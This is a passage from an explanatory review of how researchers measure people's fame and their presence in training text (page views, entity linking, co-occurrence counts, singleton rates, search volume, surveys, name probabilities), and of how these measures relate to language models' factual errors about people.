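Here L is the number of language editions, A is the number of years between the person's birth and 2013, and v is the number of page views outside the English edition. CV is the standard deviation of the person's monthly page views divided by their average, so a brief spike lowers the score. L* is the effective number of languages. It is 30 if 30 editions have equal shares of a person's views, but close to 1 if nearly all the views are in one edition. Anyone born less than 70 years before 2013 loses (70 - A)/7 points.

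The last rule takes five points from a 35-year-old, who would need about 148 times as many non-English page views to make them up. This makes the index a poor stand-in for exposure, because being 35 doesn't reduce the amount of training text about a singer. The rule may be reasonable for a measure of historical importance, and Yu and colleagues report that the index correlates highly with achievement in tennis, swimming, car racing and chess.

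KGHaluBench combines seven numbers into a score: page views, site links, neighbouring entities, identifiers in other databases, article length, statements and the references that support them. To set the weights, the researchers asked 34 models 1,500 questions each, then trained a program on 70% of the results to predict from the seven numbers how well the models would know an entity. The paper doesn't list the weights, so readers can't tell how much of the score comes from page views.

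Learned weights also introduce circularity, because if researchers choose weights that predict models' mistakes, a link between the score and mistakes is partly built in. The researchers did test their difficulty estimate, which also reflects the facts asked for, on the remaining 30% of questions. It had a moderate rank correlation of -0.403 with the models' scores, but the same 34 models were given both sets of questions.

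### The scientist study

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, measure a scientist's fame with a simpler composite, the plain average of three normalised numbers: the length of the scientist's Wikipedia article, its page views from 2020 to 2025, and its number of external links. These links lead out of the article, mostly to other websites, so they are not backlinks.

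The study tests whether models choose the wrong scientist because that scientist is more famous. Each of its 2,925 questions names two similar scientists and gives a description that fits both, followed by a fact that rules one out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and the model must choose between Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. The researchers tested four models without web search, each with less and with more reasoning. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. An answer that named neither scientist counted as an error, but this happened only twice.

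The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions. If fame made no difference, about 61.3% of the errors should also fall on those questions. The actual share was between 44.6% and 57.1%, depending on the model and setting. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning had the highest share. Most of its 1,089 errors favoured the more famous scientist, but only because the wrong candidate was more famous in most questions. Its error rate was 34.7% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 41.3% otherwise. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning, the rates were 17.4% and 34.2%.

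The models were therefore not simply drawn to famous names. A likely explanation is that a famous wrong candidate is easier to rule out, since nearly every model was trained on text saying that Einstein won the Nobel Prize. Hu and colleagues also asked about the relevant fact for each scientist separately. When a model answered only one of these two questions correctly, it made more errors on the main question if it had missed the one about the wrong candidate. This fits the idea that being able to recall that particular fact matters more than general fame.

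The result applies mainly to well-documented scientists. To find similar pairs, the researchers multiplied each pair's similarity score by m/(m + 7), where m is the number of attributes recorded for the less documented scientist. This reduces the score to 22% of its original value when m is 2, but only to 80% when m is 28, so the test rarely included obscure scientists.

The average also hides which part of fame matters. Two scientists can have the same score when one has a long article that few people read and the other has a short article that many people read. If errors fell with article length but rose with page views, the two effects could cancel out and fame would seem irrelevant. Equal weights also favor article size, because longer articles tend to have more references and so more external links. Two of the three parts therefore largely measure the size of the article, and only one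 measures how many people read it.

The method of normalisation can matter as much as the weights. Hu and colleagues say that they normalise each number across all the scientists, but not whether they take logarithms first. Here are two invented scientists, in a collection where the largest values are 200,000 characters, 40 million views and 400 external links:

| | Chemist | Botanist |
|---|---|---|
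| Article length (characters) | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Page views | 800,000 | 40,000 |
| External links | 40 | 60 |
| Average after dividing each number by the largest | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Average after doing the same with logarithms | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The chemist has 20 times as many readers as the botanist, but the botanist ranks as more famous on the ordinary scale. Page views are so heavy-tailed that article length and external links decide the order on that scale. With logarithms, the chemist ranks slightly ahead.

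Equal weights have an advantage over learned ones because researchers can't adjust them to produce the result they want. They also do little harm if all the parts rank people in nearly the same order. A study that uses equal weights should show that the parts agree this closely, or repeat its main comparison with each part separately. For the scientists, that would mean reporting how often the wrong candidate had more page views, and how often that candidate had the longer article, among all the questions and among the errors.

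## Mentions of the person, and of the fact, in training text

When developers publish a model's training text, researchers can count mentions of a person directly instead of using page views or Wikipedia's own counts. Mozafari and colleagues counted mentions in the 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train the open OLMo models. The hard part is working out which words refer to the person.

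Take an invented goalkeeper, Daniel Frost, whom supporters call "Frosty". Suppose researchers split a corpus, or body of text, into passages of a few hundred words, and 300 of those passages mention him. His full name appears in 100 of them. He is only "Frosty" in another 60, and only "he" or "the goalkeeper" in the remaining 140, which come from the middle of longer articles. The corpus also contains 50 passages about a geologist named Daniel Frost and 500 about Frosty the Snowman.

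### Three ways to find mentions

The simplest method is exact string search, which looks for a fixed sequence of words. Reading trillions of words afresh for every name would take far too long, so Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, use an index called a suffix array. To build one, a program lists every position in the text and sorts the positions by the words that follow. For the text "he saw her and he left", the sorted list is:

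1. and he left
2. he left
3. he saw her and he left
4. her and he left
5. left
6. saw her and he left

Both uses of "he" are now next to each other, in places 2 and 3. To count a name, the program only has to find the first and last entries that begin with it, which it can do by repeatedly halving the list. This takes about 40 steps for a trillion entries. Infini-gram counts a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average, however common the phrase is. Liu and colleagues indexed four open corpora with 5 trillion tokens in total. The tool can also find documents that contain two phrases, such as "Daniel Frost" and "Sheffield", which gives a rough co-occurrence count.

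A search for "Daniel Frost" would find 150 passages, but 50 of them are about the geologist, and it would miss 200 passages about the goalkeeper that don't give his full name. Adding his nickname would bring in 60 more passages about him, along with 500 about the snowman. Infini-gram is case-sensitive, but WIMBD, another search tool, ignores case, so it would also find every "frosty morning".

Entity linking uses the surrounding words to tell namesakes apart. A program finds phrases that look like names and searches a database such as Wikidata for everything each one could refer to. It then compares the text around the phrase with a description of each candidate and chooses the closest match. It should link a "Daniel Frost" who saves a penalty to the goalkeeper and one who studies sediment to the geologist. It can also link "Frosty" to the goalkeeper when the context is football. If it made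 no mistakes, it would find 160 passages about the goalkeeper and none about anyone else.

Linkers make mistakes, and they can't link a mention to someone who isn't in the database. When Gottesman and colleagues checked 112 of their links by hand, they found three errors. In one, the program had linked George Kilroy, a member of an outlaw gang, to a science-fiction short story. Such errors probably affect obscure people most, since they are less likely to have a database entry. A linker may assign their mentions to a better-known namesake.

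The most complete method adds coreference resolution, which groups the words in a document that refer to the same person, such as "Daniel Frost", "the goalkeeper" and "he". If the linker has identified one member of the group, the program can identify the others. The program has to process the whole article before it is split into passages, because the name may appear only near the beginning.

Here is what each method would find, assuming that the linking programs make no mistakes:

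| Method | Passages found | About the goalkeeper | About something else | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for "Daniel Frost" | 150 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Search for "Daniel Frost" or "Frosty" | 710 | 160 | 550 | 140 |
| Entity linking | 160 | 160 | 0 | 140 |
| Entity linking with pronouns resolved | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

Resolving pronouns matters less if researchers count documents rather than mentions. An article that calls Frost "he" forty times almost always names him somewhere, so entity linking alone would find it.

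The main argument for string search is that it takes less computing. Gottesman and colleagues needed five days on eight powerful graphics processors to link entities and resolve pronouns in 3.6 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues needed about two days on a single machine with ordinary processors to index a corpus nearly 400 times as large.

### A test on 1,000 entities

To test how much the choice of method matters, Gottesman and colleagues took 1,000 entities of all kinds from PopQA, with widely varying numbers of links to them. They compared their own method, which combines Wikipedia's hyperlinks with entity linking and coreference resolution, with four string searches. Two searches used only the entity's main name, and two also used its aliases from Wikidata. They didn't run infini-gram and WIMBD, but approximated them with case-sensitive and case-insensitive searches.

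For each entity, the researchers took up to 100 passages from each method and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether each passage referred to the entity. The linked method produced more correct passages than the string searches for 66.3% to 80.4% of the entities, depending on the search. Its precision, the share of its passages that were correct, stayed above 97% however many passages were taken per entity. Precision fell to 84% for the case-sensitive search that used only the main name, and to 27% for the case-insensitive search that included aliases. Adding aliases made string search worse overall, because the wrong passages it brought in outweighed the extra correct ones.

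The limit of 100 passages affects what these comparisons measure. If an entity has thousands of mentions, every method can fill its sample, so the method with the highest precision does best. If it has only a few, the method that finds more of them usually does best. For entities in the middle of the range, the linked method found at least 20 more correct passages in 40% of cases. For the rarest entities it usually found only a few more, but those may be a large share of what the corpus contains about an obscure person.

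String searches also sometimes found fewer than ten passages for an entity with a great many mentions, and none for others with a moderate number. This could happen when writers rarely use the official form of a name. A search that misses nearly all of one person's mentions and counts mentions of a snowman as another person's puts people in the wrong fame groups. This would harm a study of fame more than missing the same share of everyone's mentions, which would leave people in the same order.

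Leaving out coreference resolution made little difference to the results, but the test could hardly have detected a benefit because Gemini received only about 130 characters of text around each mention. For example, one passage referred to Donald Trump only through the phrase "his Mexico City Policy", and it is hard to confirm from those words alone who "his" refers to.

Pronouns may also deserve less weight than names, because Gottesman and colleagues found that models learn facts better when the text names the entities explicitly. If a corpus contains one long article about Daniel Frost that mostly calls him "he", counting every pronoun as a full mention may exaggerate how much a model could learn from the article.

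### Models that merge namesakes

Models, like search tools, can mix up people who share a name. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 names, each shared by more than one Wikipedia article. For each name, they gave a model five passages retrieved from Wikipedia, possibly about different people, and asked it to write a biography.

One of the names was Dick Hanley, which belonged to both an Olympic swimmer (1936–2022) and an American football coach who died in 1970. A 13-billion-parameter version of Llama wrote about the swimmer but gave the coach's date and place of death, 16 December 1970 at Stanford University Hospital. The three other open models that Chiang and Lee tried also tended to combine people like this. A March 2023 version of ChatGPT did much better than the open models.

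Checking each claim separately can miss that a biography combines people with the same name. Every claim about Dick Hanley was true of somebody called Dick Hanley. Another biography combined three men called John Hemming and scored 100% when the researchers checked its claims one at a time, but 71% when all the claims had to be true of one man.

These models are old, and they made the mistakes when they were given the passages to read, so the study doesn't show that namesakes in the training text have the same effect. If namesakes do have that effect, the link between string counts and errors would look weaker than it is, because passages about the geologist would raise both the goalkeeper's count and the number of errors about him. Researchers could check for this by recording how many other people share each name and comparing people whose names are equally common.

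### Counting the fact instead of the person

Kandpal and colleagues used co-occurrence counts because even a perfect count of a person's mentions doesn't show whether the text contains a particular fact about them. Their results are out of date, since the models are from 2022 or earlier, but the study is still the most detailed account of how to make such a count and what can go wrong.

They first ran an entity linker over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The text came from five corpora, including ROOTS and the Pile. They matched part of ROOTS to the BLOOM models and the Pile to the GPT-Neo models. They then linked the questions and answers in two existing datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which cover all kinds of subjects, not only people. If a question mentioned several entities, they used the one that appeared most often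 with the answer. The co-occurrence count was the number of documents that mentioned both that entity and the answer.

They dropped any question with a count of zero, reasoning that the linker had probably made a mistake. This would also have removed questions about facts that the training text doesn't contain. The results therefore cover only facts with at least one supporting document, and leave out some of the people about whom a model has the least information.

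BLOOM-176B, the largest BLOOM model, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when the count of relevant documents was about 10, and more than 55% when it was about 10,000. The scoring treated any response other than an accepted answer as wrong, including a refusal. The error rate thus fell by at least 30 percentage points as the count rose a thousandfold, a slope of about -10 points or steeper per tenfold increase. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was more than four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

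A document counted as a co-occurrence may not help answer the question. The researchers chose 300 TriviaQA questions and read one counted document for each. Only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained something relevant but not the answer. For example, one included the fact that William Van Alen designed the Chrysler Building, but not that it was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. The other 40% contained nothing relevant. The paper combines the first two groups to give its counts a precision of about 60%.

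This would not change the fame slope if the share of useful documents were the same for every fact, but that share probably varies. When a person's birthplace is a large city, as Buffalo is for Judge Clark, the person and the city will appear together in many documents for reasons unrelated to the birth.

#### Whether the person's count explains errors by itself

Kandpal and colleagues also counted the documents that mention the subject of the question and, separately, those that mention the answer. Across all the questions, accuracy rose with both counts. But among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count was correlated with accuracy. They conclude that these simpler counts seem to predict accuracy only because common entities appear together more often.

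This is good evidence that a person's exposure does little to help a model with a fact that the text rarely gives. But a correlation is harder to detect in this group because the models got most of these questions wrong. The result also averages over many kinds of question, so it doesn't rule out that a lot of text about someone helps with facts that a model can estimate, such as a birth year.

#### Whether questions about rare facts are harder

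To check whether questions about rare facts are inherently harder, Kandpal and colleagues used questions from Natural Questions that five people had answered with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. They marked each person's answer against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, while the models did worst on them. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that these questions are simpler and that their articles are shorter.

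This comparison measures how hard it is to find an answer in a text rather than to remember it. In a fairer comparison, where the researchers gave the models the right paragraph too, the GPT-Neo models also became less accurate as the number of relevant documents rose. The models therefore got questions about rare facts wrong because they had to answer from memory, not because the questions were hard in themselves.

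#### What retraining adds

For their retraining experiment, the researchers first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of English web pages. They took 100 TriviaQA questions from each tenfold range of the co-occurrence count and deleted every document that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. This removed about 30% of C4. They then trained the same kind of model on what was left.

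The new model did much worse than the original on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. It did about the same on questions that had few, because the original model had already done badly on those. The new model's training was 30% shorter, which made it slightly worse in general, so the researchers compared the two models only on questions whose documents they had deleted. That doesn't remove the effect of the shorter training, but a slight general decline is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

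The experiment shows that the amount of relevant text affects the answers, but not that the statement of the fact matters more than other text about the person. Deleting every document that mentions both Dante and Florence removes the sentences that give his birthplace, but also much of the other text about his life and poems. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to delete only the sentences that state the fact.

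Kandpal and colleagues also found that, for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their size. They extended this trend to estimate that a model would need more than a billion billion parameters to match human accuracy. The trend predicted later models' accuracy poorly, as Calderon and colleagues' results for Gemini 3 Pro show.

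### Five predictors on the same questions

Gottesman and colleagues made the most direct comparison between mentions of the fact and page views. They trained their own small models on Wikipedia text in which they had linked every entity, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. They compared five predictors of a correct answer on PopQA: page views of the subject, page views of the answer, the number of passages that mention the subject, the number that mention the answer, and the number that mention both. The last, the co-occurrence count, correlated most strongly with accuracy.

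The advantage of the co-occurrence count also appeared in three models from other developers, which were trained on much more than Wikipedia. For a question about where Judge Clark was born, the number of Wikipedia passages that mention both her and Buffalo is therefore likely to predict the accuracy of a model's answer better than the number of people who read her article.

The differences in accuracy were very large. The table gives the share of PopQA questions that five small models got right, overall and where the subject and answer often appear together in Wikipedia:

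| Model | All questions | Subject and answer often together |
|---|---|---|
| LMEnt-1B | 7.4% | 66% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8.7% | 67% |
| OLMo-1B | 10.4% | 66% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 13.9% | 74% |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 14.9% | 73% |

LMEnt-1B, the researchers' own model, was right less than one time in ten overall, but about two-thirds of the time on well-supported facts. The overall figure is low mainly because PopQA contains so many rare facts. These models are tiny by present standards, so the results show how accuracy varies with support in the training text, not how often a current chatbot makes mistakes about people.

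Making the models larger helped mostly with facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages. Models of 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters differed little on rarer facts. The fame slope can become steeper as models grow, because they improve first on the facts with the most supporting passages.

A model can forget a fact it has learned, even one with a high count. The researchers tested LMEnt-1B every 20,000 training steps and found that it both learned and forgot frequent facts at higher rates than rare ones. It learned more of them than it forgot, so it improved overall. But a model may get a frequent fact wrong at one point in training and right at another, and the count alone can't predict which.

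### Birthdays that appear once

The studies described so far measure how often particular models are wrong. Kalai and colleagues instead derive a minimum error rate from the training text. In one of their examples, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Their argument uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Fifty celebrities account for 800 of them, with 16 each, and 200 other people have one each. The estimated chance that the next statement from the same source would be about somebody new is the share of statements about people who appear exactly once, which here is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. If many people appear only once, there are probably many more who, by chance, haven't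 appeared at all.

Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate. If users ask about people in the same proportions as the source mentions them, about 20% of questions will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A model that has learned to imitate the text will usually give a date, because the text does, and almost any date it gives will be wrong. The theorem puts a lower limit on the error rate that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

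error rate ≥ s - 2/W - (35 + 6 ln N)/√N - δ

Here s is the singleton rate, W is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right, so that answers it gives a 30% chance are right about 30% of the time.

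If the singleton rate is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the limit is about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with a million. With the 1,000 in the example, the formula gives no useful limit. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model's error rate can get very close to the singleton rate, so for large amounts of text the limit can't be much higher.

In this argument, the errors come from people who don't appear in the training text. The number of people who appear once only indicates how many others are missing. A model could remember the birthdays of all 200 people who appear once and still be wrong 20% of the time.

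The singleton rate is also a share of statements, not people. In the example, 200 of the 250 people (80%) appear once, but the singleton rate is 20%. The theorem assumes that celebrities come up in questions as often as they do in the text. A study that asks one question about each person, or the same number in each fame group, asks about obscure people far more often than the theorem assumes. Its overall error rate could be much higher than the singleton rate, and the theorem doesn't predict how the errors divide between groups.

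#### What the argument assumes

The theorem applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and not to occupations or nationalities, which a model can often infer. It also assumes that the text contains no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect models to make more errors when these two assumptions don't hold.

Calibration is the assumption that developers can most easily break. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated, so δ is large enough to cancel the limit. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training tends to produce calibrated models, but that later training may not keep them calibrated.

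An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), didn't include questions or the option of saying "I don't know". It also had to assume that no unseen statement was much more likely than the average one. The paper raises the possibility that hardly any fact appears only once in a corpus covering the whole web. If forty websites copy an obituary, the date of birth in it appears forty times, although only one journalist looked it up. Duplicates like these would make the singleton rate understate how many people are missing.

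#### An experiment with the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts appeared in the training data. They began with very simple models that choose each item in a list based on the item before it. The models were trained on film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared exactly once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

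The errors rose only half as fast as the singleton rate. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the models became less well calibrated as more facts appeared only once, and worse calibration reduces the theorem's lower limit on errors.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately changed the models' calibration by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This made the models overconfident about some facts and reduced false statements by up to 40%, with the singleton rate held constant. In similar tests on language models they had trained further on short biographies, the reduction was statistically clear in six of eight set-ups. Two models can thus have the same singleton rate but quite different error rates, so researchers can't predict how often a model will be wrong from the singleton rate alone.

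### When the training text is secret

Companies keep the training text of most leading models secret, so researchers sometimes count mentions in an open corpus instead. Kandpal and colleagues did this for GPT-3, using OpenWebText, a 39-gigabyte collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI had reported collecting GPT-3's text in a similar way. They scaled the counts to match the size of GPT-3's training data. The results resembled those for BLOOM, but the researchers put them in an appendix because of the uncertainty.

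The main evidence for using a stand-in corpus is that different corpora rank facts in nearly the same order. The researchers compared the co-occurrence counts for TriviaQA questions in their five corpora. The rank correlations were between 0.94 and 0.97 among ROOTS, the Pile, C4 and OpenWebText, and between 0.87 and 0.91 between Wikipedia and the other four. Gottesman and colleagues' result for models from other developers also supports this, since counts from Wikipedia alone predicted those models' answers better than page views did. For sorting fairly well-known facts into broad groups, an open corpus in the same language and from the same period is probably good enough.

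Document counts from one corpus are a less reliable guide to counts in another when the people are obscure. Most TriviaQA questions are about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents in the Pile, and over such a wide range, a few differences in how corpora rank the rarest facts barely lower the correlation. If two corpora rank ten facts identically except that the three rarest are in reverse order, rho is still 0.95. Judge Clark's birthplace might be in two documents in one corpus, five in another and none in a third, and the correlations between corpora would still be high.

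Some of the agreement between corpora may also come from shared errors, because Kandpal and colleagues used the same entity linker on every corpus. If it counted mentions of the geologist as mentions of the goalkeeper in all of them, the corpora would agree more closely. The corpora also overlap, since the Pile includes a copy of English Wikipedia.

Even if the counts in two corpora had a perfect rank correlation, researchers couldn't use the counts from one for the other. The Pile is about 21 times the size of OpenWebText, so a fact that appears once in OpenWebText may appear many times in the Pile. Multiplying the OpenWebText counts to make up for the difference in size wouldn't solve the problem, because a fact missing from OpenWebText would still have a count of zero. Researchers therefore can't use an open corpus to tell whether a secret one contains a particular rare fact, or to work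 out the secret corpus's singleton rate.

All five corpora are from 2022 or earlier, and Kandpal and colleagues used only the English part of ROOTS. Their counts are therefore a poor guide to how often a recent model's training text mentions people who became famous later or who are known mainly in other languages.

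## Search volume, recognition surveys and the model's own familiarity

Search volume, or how often people look someone up in a search engine, measures attention, as page views do. But researchers can use it for people who have no Wikipedia article, and they don't need access to a model's training text. They can also get separate figures for each country.

### What Google Trends provides

Google gives advertisers average search volumes, but its main public source, Google Trends, provides an index rather than a count. According to Google, the index uses a sample of searches and leaves out repeat searches by the same person within a short time. Google divides the searches for a name by all searches in the same place and period, then scales the results from 0 to 100.

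The index is least reliable for obscure people. A name with few searches gets a 0. Google adds random noise to protect privacy, so an isolated spike for Judge Clark may not reflect any real searches. The index also leaves out searches with apostrophes, which could lower the figures for people called O'Connor or O'Brien.

A researcher can enter a person in Google Trends as a search term or as a topic. Google's *Compare Trends search terms* explains that a term of several words matches any search that includes all of them, in any order. "Mary Clark" would include searches for every Mary Clark, but not for misspellings of the name. A topic groups searches for the same subject in all languages. Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends* recommends topics where Google offers them, and warns against comparing topics with terms. This advice is hard to follow in a study of fame, because Google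 is more likely to offer a topic for a celebrity than for a village mayor. If the study used topics for the famous and terms for everyone else, searches for namesakes would raise the figures mainly for obscure people.

### Comparing people across requests

Trends allows only a few names in each request and scales each request separately. Suppose that in one month people search for the television contestant 50,000 times, the novelist 5,000 times, the footballer 2,000 times and Judge Clark 200 times, and that this is the busiest month for all four. Each row below is a separate request and gives the values for that month:

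| Names in the request | Contestant | Novelist | Footballer | Judge Clark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | – | 100 | – | – |
| Footballer | – | – | 100 | – |
| Contestant and novelist | 100 | 10 | – | – |
| Contestant and footballer | 100 | – | 4 | – |
| Contestant and Judge Clark | 100 | – | – | 0 |
| Novelist and footballer | – | 100 | 40 | – |
| Footballer and Judge Clark | – | – | 100 | 10 |

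In the first two requests, the novelist and the footballer both score 100, although the novelist had two and a half times as many searches. With the contestant added to both requests, the novelist scores 10 and the footballer scores 4, and these scores can be compared. But the contestant is a poor reference for Judge Clark, whose score of 0.4 rounds to 0.

A chain of requests solves this. The novelist has 10% of the contestant's searches, the footballer has 40% of the novelist's, and Judge Clark has 10% of the footballer's. Multiplying these percentages gives Judge Clark 0.4% of the contestant's searches. Because Google rounds each score, the true figure could be between about 0.36% and 0.45%. A shorter chain without the novelist gives a wider range, 0.33% to 0.47%, because rounding causes a larger percentage error in a score of 4 than in a score of 10 or 40.

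West (2020) automated this method in *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series*. His program builds a bank of reference searches ranging from very rare to very common, and finds the chains between them with the least rounding error. In a test on Bavarian towns, it needed two requests on average to place a new search on the common scale. Peak interest in Munich was about 2% of that in "facebook", and peak interest in the small town of Arnstorf was about 0.003%. The method can't place a name that scores 0 even when it is requested alone.

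Google (2025) has since announced a service for programmers that uses the same scale for every request and covers the previous five years. It still doesn't give absolute numbers, and Google opened the first version only to testers who applied.

Even for famous people, search volume depends on the dates a researcher chooses. Ramirez and Hagen found regular weekly or yearly cycles in searches for some people, especially Fidel Castro and the writer Elie Wiesel, and suggested that students' assignments caused the cycles. A study that used only July could rank Wiesel lower than one that used a month during term.

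### Page hits

Researchers have measured fame both by search volume, which depends on how many people look someone up, and by page hits, the number of pages a search engine returns for a name. Page hits depend on how many web pages contain the name, so they are closer to a mention count, but the search company doesn't explain how it produces the numbers.

Ramirez and Hagen's 2018 study counted page hits on Google, items on Google News, and edits and views of the person's Wikipedia article. The page hits varied in ways that have little to do with fame. The novelist Harper Lee had 59.6 million, about 100 times as many as the actor Alan Rickman, who had 585,000. Yet he scored slightly higher in the researchers' survey of how well people knew each name. Prince had 768 million, no doubt partly because "prince" is an ordinary word. Ramirez and Hagen point out that many common names return between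 100,000 and a million pages, so page hits hardly distinguish between people who aren't celebrities. For the news count, they added the person's profession to the search, which would remove some namesakes.

Researchers can also use page hits to approximate a co-occurrence count. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) searches for pages that contain both the name of a concept and its code in a technical vocabulary, then compares the number of hits with how accurately models give the code. The same method would work for "Daniel Frost" and "Sheffield", but it would also count pages about the geologist.

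### Web traffic in studies of errors

Studies of models' factual errors rarely, if ever, sort people by search volume. The nearest example is *Head-to-Tail* (2023), which uses activity on the film website IMDb. It adds up the votes users cast on the titles a person is known for, regardless of the ratings given.

This measures the audience for someone's work rather than interest in the person. A sound editor known for three hit films would get the same score as an actor known for the same three, although the actor is far better known and has been written about far more. If a model made more mistakes about the sound editor, the study would record the difference as one between equally famous people.

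### Recognition surveys

The most direct way to measure fame is to ask people who they know of. Ramirez and Hagen surveyed 50 undergraduates at the University of Florida in 2017 about 20 people who had recently died. Each student saw 50 pairs of names and chose the person they knew more about, or said they had no preference. The students chose one of the two people in 1,679 of the 2,500 comparisons.

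The researchers turned these choices into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of individual matches. If two people have ratings p and q, the chance that a student chooses the first is p/(p + q). The researchers found the ratings that best fit all the choices. Muhammad Ali had the highest, 0.18, and the singer George Michael had 0.040, so the model predicts that about 82% of students with a preference between them would choose Ali. The activist Afeni Shakur had the lowest, 0.0029.

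A survey measures fame only among the people who take it. The Mexican singer Juan Gabriel came 16th of the 20, and would surely have done much better in Mexico City. Ramirez and Hagen also chose names that students were likely to know, leaving out academics, classical musicians and foreign athletes, among others.

The length of the list is another limit. A list of 20 names has 190 pairs, and about 13 students saw each one. A list of 1,000 names has 499,500 pairs, so the same coverage would take about 130,000 students. Students don't need to compare every pair, because the model can link two people through others who were compared with both. But comparisons between obscure people provide little information, since most students know neither. The researchers left out the "no preference" answers, and the ratings of the least-known people were proportionally about twice as uncertain as those of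 the best-known.

A simpler survey asks whether people have heard of each person, so the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of names. But it still can't rank obscure people. If one adult in 5,000 has heard of Judge Clark, there is about a 67% chance that nobody in a random sample of 2,000 has. For a village mayor known to one adult in 50,000, the chance is 96%. Both would usually score zero, although the judge is ten times as well known. Some people would also say they had heard of the judge because they know a different Mary Clark.

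### The probability that a model gives to a name

Researchers can also use the model itself to measure familiarity. They can prompt it to rate or compare people's fame, as Mozafari and colleagues did, or calculate the probability it assigns to a person's name.

A language model processes text in tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To score a name, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* takes the logarithm of the probability of each token in the name, given the ones before it, and averages them:

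familiarity = (log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log P_L) / L

Here L is the number of tokens. The average prevents long names from scoring lower merely because they have more tokens.

The researchers used this score to check whether page views reflect what models have learned. They compared the score with page views in 22 open models, using names of all kinds of entities, not just people. The mean rank correlation was 0.70, ranging from 0.51 to 0.85. Both extremes came from the Qwen2.5 family, where the correlation rose steadily from the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (32 billion). Page views therefore seem to be a better measure of how familiar a name is to larger models, at least within this family.

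For people, the score has the same weakness as a string search, because it applies to a name rather than a person. Suppose a judge is called Mary Clark, and a model gives "Mary" a probability of 1 in 1,000 and "Clark" after it 1 in 100. In base-10 logarithms, her average is (-3 - 2)/2 = -2.5. A famous violinist has an unusual name of three tokens, with probabilities of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, so her average is (-5 - 2 - 1)/3, or about -2.7. The judge scores higher because "Mary" and "Clark" are common names, even if the model has learned nothing about her.

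*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) avoids much of this problem by testing how strongly a model links a name to a fact. Suppose the model's next word is 20 times as likely to be "biologist" after "Jane Doe's profession is" as after "This person's profession is". Some of that increase may come from the look of the name, so Staufer repeats the test with scrambled versions such as "Jane Eod". If those make "biologist" four times as likely, the corrected increase is fivefold. Staufer counts the fact as memorised if the true answer scores higher than 100 alternatives after this correction.

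He applied this to 100 well-known and 100 lesser-known people from Wikidata, using five kinds of fact and 11 ways of phrasing each. By a strict measure that requires consistency across the phrasings, Llama 3.1 8B had memorised 38.8% of the facts about the well-known group and 22.4% of those about the lesser-known group. This correction makes the score much more specific to the person, but the score then comes close to measuring the same knowledge that a study of errors is meant to test.

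### The circularity objection

That closeness leads to an objection to using any measure taken from the model to explain its errors:

1. To show that fame explains errors, a study needs a measure of fame that doesn't itself depend on how well the model knows each person.
2. A model's familiarity score and its answers come from the same parameters, which developers trained on the same text.
3. Anything that weakens the model's knowledge of a person can therefore lower the score and cause errors as well. For example, the developers may have filtered out the websites that discuss the person.
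4. A correlation between the score and errors would therefore appear even if public fame made no difference.

Such a correlation doesn't show that fame explains errors, because it may only reflect that a model makes more mistakes about people it is less familiar with.

The third premise is weaker for name probability than for Staufer's measure. A model can assign a high probability to the name "Mary Clark" but get the judge's birthplace wrong, so a link between name probability and errors is not true by definition. But the explanation still doesn't hold, because name probability also depends on how common a name is and so isn't a good measure of fame either. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* uses page views for its main results because they don't depend on any model's training data. The correlation of 0.70 between name probability and page views isn't circular,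 because it doesn't involve errors.

The usual reply is that a predictor doesn't have to be an independent cause. A score that reflects gaps in the model's knowledge could be more useful for deciding whether to look Judge Clark up than her page views, which are the same for every model. This reply is sound for prediction, but it doesn't answer the objection when a study claims to explain errors.

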